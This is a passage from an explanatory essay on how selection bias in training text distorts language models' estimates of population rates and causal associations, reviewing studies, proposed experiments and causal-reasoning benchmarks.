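The sum of the block group figures is 20% below the tract figure in one tract and 39% above it in the other. Shah and colleagues found this pattern in a test of 300 tracts. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the sum was 2% below the tract figure in tracts with two block groups and 37% above it in tracts with six or seven.

Some tracts contain only one block group, so both names refer to the same area. Calling such an area a block group instead of a tract still lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's estimate by 17%, GPT-6 Luna's by 27% and GPT-5.4's by 29%. All three models gave Cook County's exact 2020 population every time, but almost none of their answers for smaller areas matched the census, which publishes those figures too. Models probably memorize a figure only if many documents repeat it.

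One remedy for this inconsistency is to use the sum of the block-group estimates as the tract estimate, which made the tract estimate more accurate in all three models.

None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models of December 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 are much closer to those three than the models tested in Plečko and colleagues' benchmark or OpenEstimate, which are at least a year and a half old. Since larger and newer models have tended to estimate rates better, the low scores from 2025 probably understate how accurate the best models are now. But the census test shows that recent models still make systematic errors.

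### How much of the error comes from selection?

Nobody has compared models' errors with how often people write about each group or outcome, but the studies show that other causes can produce large errors.

Pulling estimates towards typical values is one of them. Shah and colleagues fitted simple regressions to figures for all the other areas in the county. This involved no selection, but their estimates failed to add up in much the same way. This pull is a reasonable response to uncertainty, and it may also explain some of the models' low press freedom ratings for free countries. In the NHANES questions, a pull towards a low typical rate would lead models to underestimate common conditions, as students did with common causes of death.

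The form of the question and post-training also matter. Phi-4's score nearly doubled when the question changed, although its training text was the same. The base and post-trained versions of Olmo 3 32B share their pretraining, but their errors when answering as individuals were 27% and 43%, respectively. Selection in the pretraining text cannot explain either difference.

Plečko and colleagues also trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on text without the usual selection. They drew 2,500 people from a national drug survey so that the sample matched the population, and had another model write a short story about each person that included every relevant fact. The training barely helped when the questions took their original form. When asked for probabilities, Llama improved on 6 of 10 tasks with one feature and Mistral on 3, but neither improved on any of the 33 tasks with more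 features. Removing selection was therefore not enough to teach these models the rates. But they saw only a small amount of this text, after ordinary pretraining, so a model trained on representative text from the start might learn more.

The direction of the errors doesn't show whether selection caused them, either. If people write more about illness than about health, a model should overestimate illness, but the guesses for NHANES were too low. However, NHANES also covers ordinary facts that few people write about, such as whether someone has ever smoked 100 cigarettes, and selection could make those seem rarer than they are.

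Most of these tests measure whether models get frequencies wrong, not whether they learn the false associations that collider bias creates. The structure score in *Population Fidelity* comes closer, and it shows that models often get the differences between groups wrong. It doesn't show whether those errors result from who gets written about.

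## How can one test whether selection produced a learned association?

Language models associate women with youth. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), ChatGPT wrote 34,560 résumés for named applicants. Applicants with female names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with male names in the same occupations. Such an association has four main rival explanations, which predict different results.

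| Source of the association | In a full census | In the training text | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature influences the other | Present | Present | Only a change in the world |
| The features share a cause | Present | Present | Comparing people who are alike in the shared cause |
| Selection | Absent or different | Present | Training on a random sample of people |
| Training or the prompt | Absent or different | Absent or weaker | A different training method or prompt |

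More than one explanation can be true, for example when selection exaggerates a real difference.

The prompt's effect is the easiest to check. When ChatGPT chose the applicant's name and sex itself, the men were still 1.3 years older than the women, so the particular names in the first test don't explain the gap. Similarly, *Strike a POSE* (2026) found that image generators drew women younger than men in 79 of 80 combinations of occupation and generator, although no prompt mentioned age. But differences in posture did depend on the prompt, since they were absent from plain portraits and appeared once the prompt named an occupation.

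Training can also widen a gap. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measured the gap between models' performance for women and for men when identifying occupations from biographies. The gap stayed at roughly 11 to 13 points over repeated rounds of training on human-written text, but generally grew when the text came from models. The training procedure caused that growth, without any new choice about whom to write about.

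### Comparing the association with a census

A census can show whether an association is real. Guilbeault and colleagues found no systematic age difference between women and men in the US workforce. In sales, women were older than men in every census year they examined, yet Google Images showed the men as older. In GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, social categories associated with men were also associated with age (a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 categories). If the text had matched the census, there would have been no distortion to attribute to selection.

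A mismatch doesn't prove selection, because people can also misrepresent the subjects they choose. Guilbeault and colleagues partly addressed this by using celebrities' true ages when the photographs were taken. Women were 6.5 years younger than men in images from the film site IMDb and 3.3 years younger in images from Wikipedia. Makeup and flattering photographs can't cause a gap in true ages, so the women in these collections really are younger than the men. Whether selection produced the gap depends on which population the images are taken to represent. If studios prefer to cast young women, the gap is real among film actors, but it is a product of selection if the images are taken to represent all adults. Guilbeault and colleagues say the mechanism is hard to identify from their data.

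When comparing texts with a census, one must also distinguish a wrong frequency from a wrong association. *Gender bias in machine learning* compared gendered words in 43,368 texts with official employment figures. The odds that a clerical worker was a man were 10.88 times as high in the texts as in the workforce, while for technicians and associate professionals they were 1.91 times as high. If both figures had been 1.91, the texts would have contained too many men but the right association between sex and these two kinds of work. Instead, the selection odds ratio between them is 10.88 / 1.91, or about 5.7, so the texts also distort the association.

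Counting gendered words can mislead, however, because writers don't always state a person's sex. In Ju and colleagues' figures, women are 29% of chief executives in US labor statistics but 91% of those whose sex Wikipedia states with the job title. The second figure is so high because Wikipedia's writers rarely put "male" before "CEO", not because they write mostly about female chief executives.

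### Raising the threshold

In the earlier example of talent and beauty, the false correlation grew stronger as fewer actors entered the record. A researcher can look for this pattern within one dataset by making the inclusion criteria progressively stricter. If the association is the same in the full population and in every more select group, selection on those criteria isn't producing it.

Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) note in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* that decades of research on expertise mostly studied young and sub-elite performers, among whom early success and practice in one discipline looked like advantages. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* reports that such advantages often weaken or reverse among world-class adults. Selection alone can produce this reversal, because a world champion who was unremarkable as a child must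 have had some other strength, yet researchers commonly conclude that the route to excellence changes near the top. In data that followed chess players and athletes over time, the patterns depended strongly on how narrowly the analysis defined "elite".

This test is not conclusive on its own, since a real change in the route to excellence would also make the association vary with the threshold. With data on the full population, a researcher can calculate how much change selection should cause. A much larger change would need another explanation.

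*Restricting range restricts conclusions* (Vaci, Gula and Bilalić, 2014) compared the international chess federation's list, which at first included only master-level players, with the German federation's register of all its members. Players typically entered the international list at about age 10 with a strong rating of 1900 and improved slowly, while those on the German register started as novices and improved quickly. Studies of the international list regularly found sex differences in how players acquire skill. Studies of full national registers suggested that participation and dropout rates could explain these differences, but the international list omits people who quit before reaching its threshold. German players may also differ from players elsewhere, so a cleaner test would apply the international list's successive thresholds to the German register.

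### Removing the suspect source

Another test is to train a model without the source suspected of creating the association. If selection in that source produced the association, it should be weaker in the new model. If it is just as strong, that is evidence against this explanation, unless other training text passed through a similar filter.

McMilin's comparison of forum names in BERT and RoBERTa is an imperfect test because the models differed in more than their exposure to Reddit. Tice and colleagues avoided that problem when they filtered out discussion of AI, but their filter removed more than the suspect stories. Training a third model with an equal amount of unrelated text removed would show whether losing text mattered in itself.

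An association can also survive the removal of its apparent source. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) reweighted training examples so that thousands of single words predicted the answer less well. The trained models still showed strong signs of the same biases, and biases involving pairs of words got worse. If removing a suspected source has little effect, that is therefore poor evidence that the source was harmless.

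### Planting a selection rule

The strongest test of whether selection can teach a model an association is to create the training text oneself. A researcher would invent a population in which two features are unrelated, choose a rule for who gets written about, and train a small model from scratch on the resulting text. Using made-up words for the features would keep the model from learning about them elsewhere.

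A control corpus should have the same frequencies but no association. For the original example of wealth and scandal, the two corpora would look like this:

| | Corpus with selection | Control corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rich nor in a scandal | 81 | 267 |
| Rich only | 450 | 264 |
| In a scandal only | 450 | 264 |
| Both | 75 | 261 |
| Scandal rate among the rich | 14% | 50% |
| Scandal rate among the non-rich | 85% | 50% |
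| Odds ratio | 0.03 | 1 |

Both corpora contain 525 rich people and 525 people in scandals, so a difference between the two models' associations could not come from how often each trait appears. If both models gave the same answers, the selection rule would not have produced the association, at least in models of that size trained on that much text.

Two recent experiments used planted text in this way but varied something other than selection. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) mixed ordinary text with synthetic comparisons, such as which of two countries is larger. With the right mix, models first favored the name that appeared more often, then relied on the names' positions, and finally learned to compare the entities correctly. With almost no synthetic text, the models kept relying on position. A planted-selection experiment should therefore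 test models at several points in training and vary the amount of planted text.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) included both correct and incorrect solutions to math problems in the training text. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct answer, compared with the 50% expected from matching the frequencies in the text. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct answer had no such advantage. Selection also leaves a consistent pattern, so a model may have no easy way to discount it.

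A successful planted experiment would show that selection can produce an association in a model. Showing that selection produced a particular association in ChatGPT would also require evidence about ChatGPT's training text.

### What can causal discovery do with selected data?

Two variables are not enough to identify selection. *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* (Dai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a direct cause, a hidden shared cause and selection can all make two variables dependent, so a test of dependence can't distinguish them.

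Four variables can be enough to test for selection. Suppose features A, B, C and D are independent in the world, but a case is recorded only if it passes four filters. One filter depends on A and B, one on B and C, one on C and D, and one on D and A. All four features can become associated in the record. But among recorded cases with the same B and D, A and C are unrelated, because no filter depends on both. Likewise, B and D are unrelated among recorded cases with the same A and C.

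Causes alone can't produce exactly this pattern. If influences linked the features in a ring, they couldn't all run in the same direction, because each feature would then cause itself. Two arrows must therefore meet at some feature, making it a collider, and holding it fixed would make its neighbors dependent. Hidden shared causes would only add arrows pointing at the features. Selection must therefore have produced the pattern, assuming the independences are not coincidences and the sample is large enough to detect them.

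Dai and colleagues extended this kind of reasoning to traits that surveys measure only indirectly, through several questions each. Their method looks for equalities such as

cov(1, 3) × cov(2, 4) = cov(1, 4) × cov(2, 3)

where cov(1, 3) is the covariance between questions 1 and 3. One hidden trait behind all four questions produces this equality, but so does selection on a weighted sum of four independent answers, so this equality alone can't separate them. Some larger patterns can. In World Values Survey data from Canada, China and Germany, the method suggested that trust in other people affected who took part. That is plausible, but the researchers had no answers from people who refused.

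Experiments provide more information if the analysis accounts for when selection happened. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) describes a hypothetical trial that recruits only Alzheimer's patients, supposing that blood glucose and hearing are unrelated but both contribute to the disease. Selection links them among the patients before treatment begins. A treatment that lowers glucose leaves hearing unchanged but alters the link, and standard methods would wrongly conclude that hearing affects glucose. A second experiment that changed hearing would reveal the error, because glucose would stay the same. In simulations, more than 70% of the causal arrows reported by the paper's new method were correct in most settings, compared with less than 65% for most older methods.

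Qiu, Montagna and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Under Hard Selection Bias*, use only observed data but require hard selection, which keeps every case inside some range of values and drops every case outside it. If p(x) is the density of cases with values x, then inside the range

log p(x | S = 1) = log p(x) − log P(S = 1)

The last term is a constant, so selection doesn't change the slope of the log density. If talent and beauty are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, the slope in the direction of talent is minus the actor's talent, whatever the actor's beauty. This remains true among actors who pass a sharp threshold, so the slopes still show that the traits were unrelated before selection, even though they are correlated among these actors.

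In one simulation with five variables and 10% of cases kept, Qiu and colleagues' method had an F1 score of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the best older method tested. F1 is 1 when a method finds every arrow and adds no false ones. The method cannot determine the direction of causation when relationships are linear and all variation is normally distributed. It also doesn't cover soft selection, in which a case's values affect its chance of entry but don't determine whether it enters. Soft selection adds log P(S = 1 | x) to the equation, which changes the slope. Most editorial selection is soft, since editors cover some minor scandals and miss some major ones.

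The researchers tested these three methods on simulations and on tables of variables such as survey answers, gene activity and protein levels, not on text corpora. *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* (2024) analyzes music, which is a little closer to text. It reports signs that the first and fifth bars of a guitar part in "Hotel California" were jointly selected, as if the composer had chosen them to fit together. But this kind of selection happens within a work and doesn't determine which people get written about. Someone applying any of these methods to biographies would first have to turn each biography into a row of a table, and the details that writers left out would create nonrandom gaps.

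### Gender and birth year

McMilin found a link between gender and birth year in BERT and RoBERTa, and researchers have run some of these tests on it. In the census comparison, the odds ratio is 2.4 among people with English Wikipedia entries but close to 1 in the population, which is consistent with selection.

The evidence on the threshold is partial and covers only the encyclopedia. In Wagner and colleagues' data, women appeared in more language editions than comparable men, but only among people born since 1900. Counting only people with entries in several editions should therefore strengthen the link, as selection predicts. These data don't show whether a model's link is also stronger for more famous people.

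McMilin compared models trained with and without a suspect source, but the comparison covered only forums and not dates, because both models had trained on Wikipedia. She also trained a smaller BERT further on biographies, but she didn't deliberately introduce a selection rule or compare the result with a corpus in which sex and birth year were unrelated. Her filtering was a further selection with an unknown effect, since it kept only the 105,000 or so of some 730,000 biographies that had a birth date, a birthplace and at least one gendered word.

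A researcher could build the missing comparison from the same encyclopedia by removing a random 58% of the biographies of women born since 1900. This would cut the odds that a biography from that period is about a woman by a factor of 2.4, making women about equally scarce before and after 1900. A full version would balance every decade. The researcher could then train two small models from scratch, one on the balanced biographies and the other on the original collection with the same number of biographies removed at random. If both models favored "she" for later dates equally strongly, the changing share of women among the subjects could not be the main cause. The old habit of writing "he" for anyone, or the way biographies describe public life in earlier periods, would then be a better explanation.

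## When does a predictor mistake an effect of selection for a cause?

In the original example of wealth and scandal, newspapers report scandals for 14% of the rich people they cover and 85% of the others. But in the whole population the rate is 10% for everyone, and making someone rich would not keep them out of a scandal. A model that predicts newspaper text well has learned that rich people in the newspapers have fewer scandals, but someone who asks it how to avoid a scandal is treating that pattern as an effect of wealth.

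The three kinds of claim can come apart in different ways, as some earlier examples show.

| Features | Link in the record | Link in the world | Would changing the first change the second? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth and scandal | Negative | None | No |
| Carrying matches and lung cancer | Positive | Positive | No |
| Smoking and lung cancer | Positive | Positive | Yes |
| Malaria and salmonella, with uninfected hospital patients as the comparison | Negative | Probably positive | Probably |

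Reading more newspapers would not expose the mistake about wealth. Take 1,000 people who are not rich, 100 of whom will be in scandals. Newspapers would cover 50 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900, so 85% of the people covered would be in scandals. If a donor made all 1,000 rich beforehand, 100 would still be in scandals. Newspapers would now cover 75 of those 100 and 450 of the others, so the share of covered people in scandals would fall to 14%. The donation would seem to have prevented scandals, as a reader of the newspapers would have predicted, even though it had only changed who got covered.

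### Seeing, intervening and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about cause and effect into three levels. Seeing covers what people can observe, such as how often rich people are in scandals. Intervening covers what would happen if someone changed a variable, such as by giving people money. Imagining covers how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different, such as whether a certain rich man would have avoided his scandal if he had been poor.

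The Causal Hierarchy Theorem, as Plečko and colleagues explain it, states that answers at one level generally do not determine the answers at a higher level unless someone adds causal assumptions. This is true even of a complete record with no selection. Suppose a census of 10,000 people finds scandals among 20% of the 1,000 rich and 10% of the rest. Two different worlds could produce these figures:

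- Wealth itself raises the chance of a scandal from 10% to 20%. If everyone became rich, the rate would be 20%.
- Wealth has no effect. Risk-takers have a 20% chance of a scandal and other people 5%, and all of the rich but only a third of the rest are risk-takers. If everyone became rich, the rate would stay at its present 11%.

An experiment that gave money to randomly chosen people would distinguish these worlds, but it could still leave open how money affects individuals. If 10% of the people who got money and 10% of those who didn't were in scandals, the money might have affected nobody, or it might have prevented a scandal for one person in ten and caused one for another one in ten.

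A selected record is weaker evidence about causes than a census, since it may not even match what would be observed in the whole population. Plečko and colleagues therefore argue that language models' poor knowledge of population rates casts doubt on their causal knowledge too. They prove that a model with the wrong rates has no guarantee of valid causal conclusions, but its conclusions can still be correct. Someone can know that smoking causes lung cancer without knowing how many people smoke, and a model's training text can include reports of experiments as well as observations.

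### When a model's own choice becomes evidence

A model can also confuse seeing with intervening when it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls the resulting errors delusions. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize.

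The model then has to choose a box without being given the prize's location. It picks one at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and assigns a probability of 1 to finding the prize, when the real probability is 1/2. In Pearl's notation, it uses P(prize | box opened) when it needs P(prize | do(box opened)). The "do" means that the box was chosen by outside intervention, so the choice carries no information about where the prize is.

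Their example with five slot machines shows how such an error can persist. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. At first, the model gives each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it plays one and loses. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, the chance it assigns to that machine rises to 33%, because the expert's supposed choice counts as stronger evidence than the loss. If it learns only from the loss, the chance falls to 8%. In one simulated run, a model that mistook its own choices for the expert's played the same poor machine 19 times out of 20.

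Delusions and collider bias have different causal structures. In the delusion, the location of the prize is a hidden shared cause of the expert's choice and what is in the opened box. The expert's videos would show only prizes even if the record included every attempt. Collider bias could produce the same false certainty if contestants guessed at random and uploaded a video only when they won. The location and the guess would then both affect whether a video exists, and every video would show a prize. If these contestants uploaded all their attempts, half of the videos would show frogs.

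The two errors can also combine. Suppose a model trained on the newspapers is writing about a real person and invents the detail that she is not rich. If it then treats its own words as evidence, it will put the chance that she was in a scandal at 85%. Ortega and colleagues point out that language models normally read their own earlier words the same way they read the user's. They expect this to do little harm when the conversation contains plenty of information about the hidden facts, and more when it is ambiguous. Their remedy is to let the model act during training and have the expert show what they would have done at each point. They consider doing this with recordings alone an open problem.

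### Can a good enough predictor escape?

One view is that a sufficiently good predictor will learn about the unselected world because this helps it predict text. The argument extends Hubinger and colleagues' comparison of data collection to a camera. A model could know that 10% of people who are not rich are in scandals, and that newspapers cover 50% of those people but only 1% of the others. It could then work out the rate in newspapers:

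(10% × 50%) / (10% × 50% + 90% × 1%) = 85%

Such a model would predict newspaper text well and could give the true rate of 10% when someone asked about the population. Modeling how writers select what to report would also help it predict other kinds of text, such as articles about media bias.

The opposing view is that training doesn't require the model to find this explanation. The model would predict newspapers equally well if it believed that 50% of people who are not rich are in scandals, and that newspapers cover 50% of those people and 9% of the others. These numbers also give 85%, so no amount of newspaper text would favor either belief, as with the two worlds that left the same record. The model would have to choose between the beliefs based on some other tendency, such as a preference for simple explanations.

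These views conflict less than they seem to, because censuses and surveys in the training text can settle the question for some features but not others. But even a model that fully corrected for selection would capture only what people could observe. It would still need experiments or causal assumptions to predict the effect of making someone rich.

### Causal parrots

Text does contain many such assumptions, stated in words. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) use this fact to explain how language models can answer causal questions without, in their view, understanding causes. Someone could learn that altitude affects temperature by studying measurements from many places, or by reading an encyclopedia article that says so. The researchers argue that language models do the second and recite what they have read.

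Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person, with a correlation of 0.79, probably because they are richer. Those figures alone cannot show whether chocolate helps people win. But a model's training text can also include a sentence saying that it doesn't, which answers a question about intervention. Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. They conjecture that a model gives the right causal answer only when the fact was in its training text and repeating it suited the training objective.

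They acknowledge that most of this conjecture is nearly impossible to check. Their tests give it mixed support. On 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got all of them right. They suggest that GPT-4 may have seen the questions, since an earlier version of the paper was already public. GPT-4 could also have learned a general rule about chains of causes and applied it to new letters.

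Another reply is that people also learn most causal facts by reading. Few readers have tested whether smoking causes cancer, yet they can use the fact sensibly. The practical question is whether a model can go beyond the facts it has read. A model that only repeats what it has read may correctly explain the textbook example of why talent and beauty are negatively correlated among Hollywood actors, then fail on a pair of features that nobody has written about.

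### Colliders with unfamiliar names

Testing this requires unfamiliar causes, but Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) began with familiar ones in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* They gave four models the same problems that 48 students had answered in an earlier experiment. In one problem, urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. The models had to estimate how likely one cause was, given information about the effect and the other cause. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus judged one cause less likely when the other was present, which is called explaining away. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro judged it more likely. The students explained away only weakly.

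Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, tested more than 20 models and replaced the names of the variables with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig" in some of the problems. Nobody can have written about what causes u8jzPde0Ig. They measured explaining away as

P(cause 1 | effect, cause 2 absent) − P(cause 1 | effect, cause 2 present)

For the two coins and the bell, the difference is 100% − 50%, or 50 percentage points. The students' difference was about 10 points, and most models' were well above that. Without information about the effect, most models also treated the two causes as independent, whereas the students tended to think that one cause made the other more likely. Irrelevant sentences in the prompt weakened explaining away in many models, but asking for step-by-step reasoning largely restored it.

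This is good evidence against the strongest form of the parrot argument, because the models applied a pattern to variables they could not have read about. It does not show that they reason better than the students, because the problems omit how strong the causes are and whether there are others, and so have no single right answer. People who allow for unmentioned causes should explain away less. The prompts also describe the whole causal structure, including the collider, while an ordinary question about rich people leaves out the fact that newspapers chose whom to cover.

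### Questions that tempt a model with a correlation

The CLadder benchmark, introduced in 2023, comes closer to the mistake about wealth. It generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels, including some about collider bias. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), early models such as the original GPT-3 scored near chance, and even the best method did worse at each higher level. *From GPT-4 to Gemini and Beyond* (2024) tried a CLadder question about appearance, talent and fame. Gemini Pro answered incorrectly. Another model also started with the wrong answer, but then correctly explained that appearance need not affect talent among famous people.

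Models released since then score much higher overall, but Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, doubt that these models are reasoning about causes. The table shows their results on 432 new collider questions. Each question gives a correlation among selected cases and asks whether one feature affects the other.

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
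|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73% | 70% |

A random forest, a simple statistical model, scored 100% using only surface cues such as certain words and the length of the question. It could do so because one feature never affects the other, so the answer is "no" if the question asks whether it does and "yes" if the question asks whether it does not. GPT-5.5's 95% could therefore reflect real understanding of colliders or just a habit of denying that there is an effect.

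Clarke and colleagues think that recent models probably saw CLadder questions in training and learned such shortcuts. When they removed the causal structure from questions of all types, five models' accuracy fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they removed numbers needed for the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. But shortcuts explain the collider results poorly, because a model that had learned the shortcut for these questions should have scored close to 100%, and most did not. The low scores are more informative than the high ones because they show that several recent models often get these questions wrong when they answer immediately. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored above 90% on explaining away under the same conditions, so skill at one collider task does not ensure skill at the other.

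### Fewer hints, and more evidence about one group

People rarely mention selection effects when they ask real questions. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on datasets containing 15 kinds of statistical trap, including Berkson's paradox among hospital patients. The easiest questions named the problem or what to adjust for, and the hardest included no hints. Across all 15 traps, the best model, o4-mini, scored 61% on the easiest questions and 18% on the hardest. It scored 33% on the hardest when it could write and run code.

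Some of this drop comes from the marking scheme. For full marks on Berkson's paradox, an answer had to describe the collider, state that the diseases were independent, propose a method of correction and conclude that there was no real link. A model could avoid the trap and still lose marks for omitting one of these steps. The models are also old now. But the benchmark tests whether a model checks for a problem nobody mentioned, which the collider problems with random names do not.

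Du and colleagues also found that a drink's name could affect a model's answer more than the data did. They gave three models figures on a drink's effect on health, calling the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated HealthPlus beneficial and UltraSugar harmful regardless of the figures. A model that has learned from newspapers that wealth goes with fewer scandals might likewise keep predicting this even when a user supplies better data.

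Selection can also leave a model with much more evidence about one group than another. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models and 100 people for illusory correlation, which is perceiving a link that the evidence does not support. The study presented 18 good and 8 bad deeds by members of one community, and 9 good and 4 bad by members of another, so 69% of the deeds were good in both. When asked to choose a teammate, people picked the second community 46% of the time. The models picked it 15% of the time on average, and GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, picked it 12% of the time.

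Mai and colleagues interpret this as a stronger illusion in models than in people, but a cautious statistician might make the same choice. One who added an imaginary good deed and an imaginary bad deed to each community's record would estimate the share of good deeds at 68% for the larger community and 67% for the smaller. That small difference is enough to decide every choice. In a further test, the larger community had a slightly lower share of good deeds (16 of 24, compared with 9 of 13), and GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller one only 31% of the time. The same statistician would now choose the smaller community, but one who added five good and five bad deeds to each record would still choose the larger.

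Whichever interpretation is right, this is not collider bias, because the statements contain no link between community and conduct. It still matters for selected text, because if a model's outputs favor whichever group has more written about it, unequal coverage could benefit that group even when the coverage itself is fair.

### Why knowing about the paradox may not help

A model can explain Berkson's paradox correctly and still generate the claim that wealth protects people from scandal. When a question names the paradox, it resembles text from a statistics textbook, where a correct explanation usually follows. A question about how rich people behave is closer to newspaper text, which usually repeats the association produced by selection.

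To connect the two, the model has to recognize that its impression of rich people comes from selected cases, even though this isn't stated in the question. Extended reasoning gives it a chance to do this before answering, which may be why GPT-5.5 did so much better on CLadder's collider questions with reasoning. But GPT-5.6 Sol did no better, so extra reasoning is not always enough.

A model that identifies the selection would still need outside information to recover the true rates. It could also overcorrect and attribute a real effect, such as that of smoking on lung cancer, to selection. CLadder's collider questions would not detect this error, because the correct answer to them is always that there is no effect.

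A better test would use a planted record like the one proposed for finding out whether selection produced an association, and a few documents explaining how its writers chose their subjects. Researchers would ask the model how common scandals are among rich people and others in the record, how common they are among the same groups in the population, and whether becoming rich would change a person's chance of a scandal. They would also need a second record in which wealth does prevent scandals. A model that distinguished the three questions would give different answers about the first record and its population, and would report an effect of wealth only for the second record.
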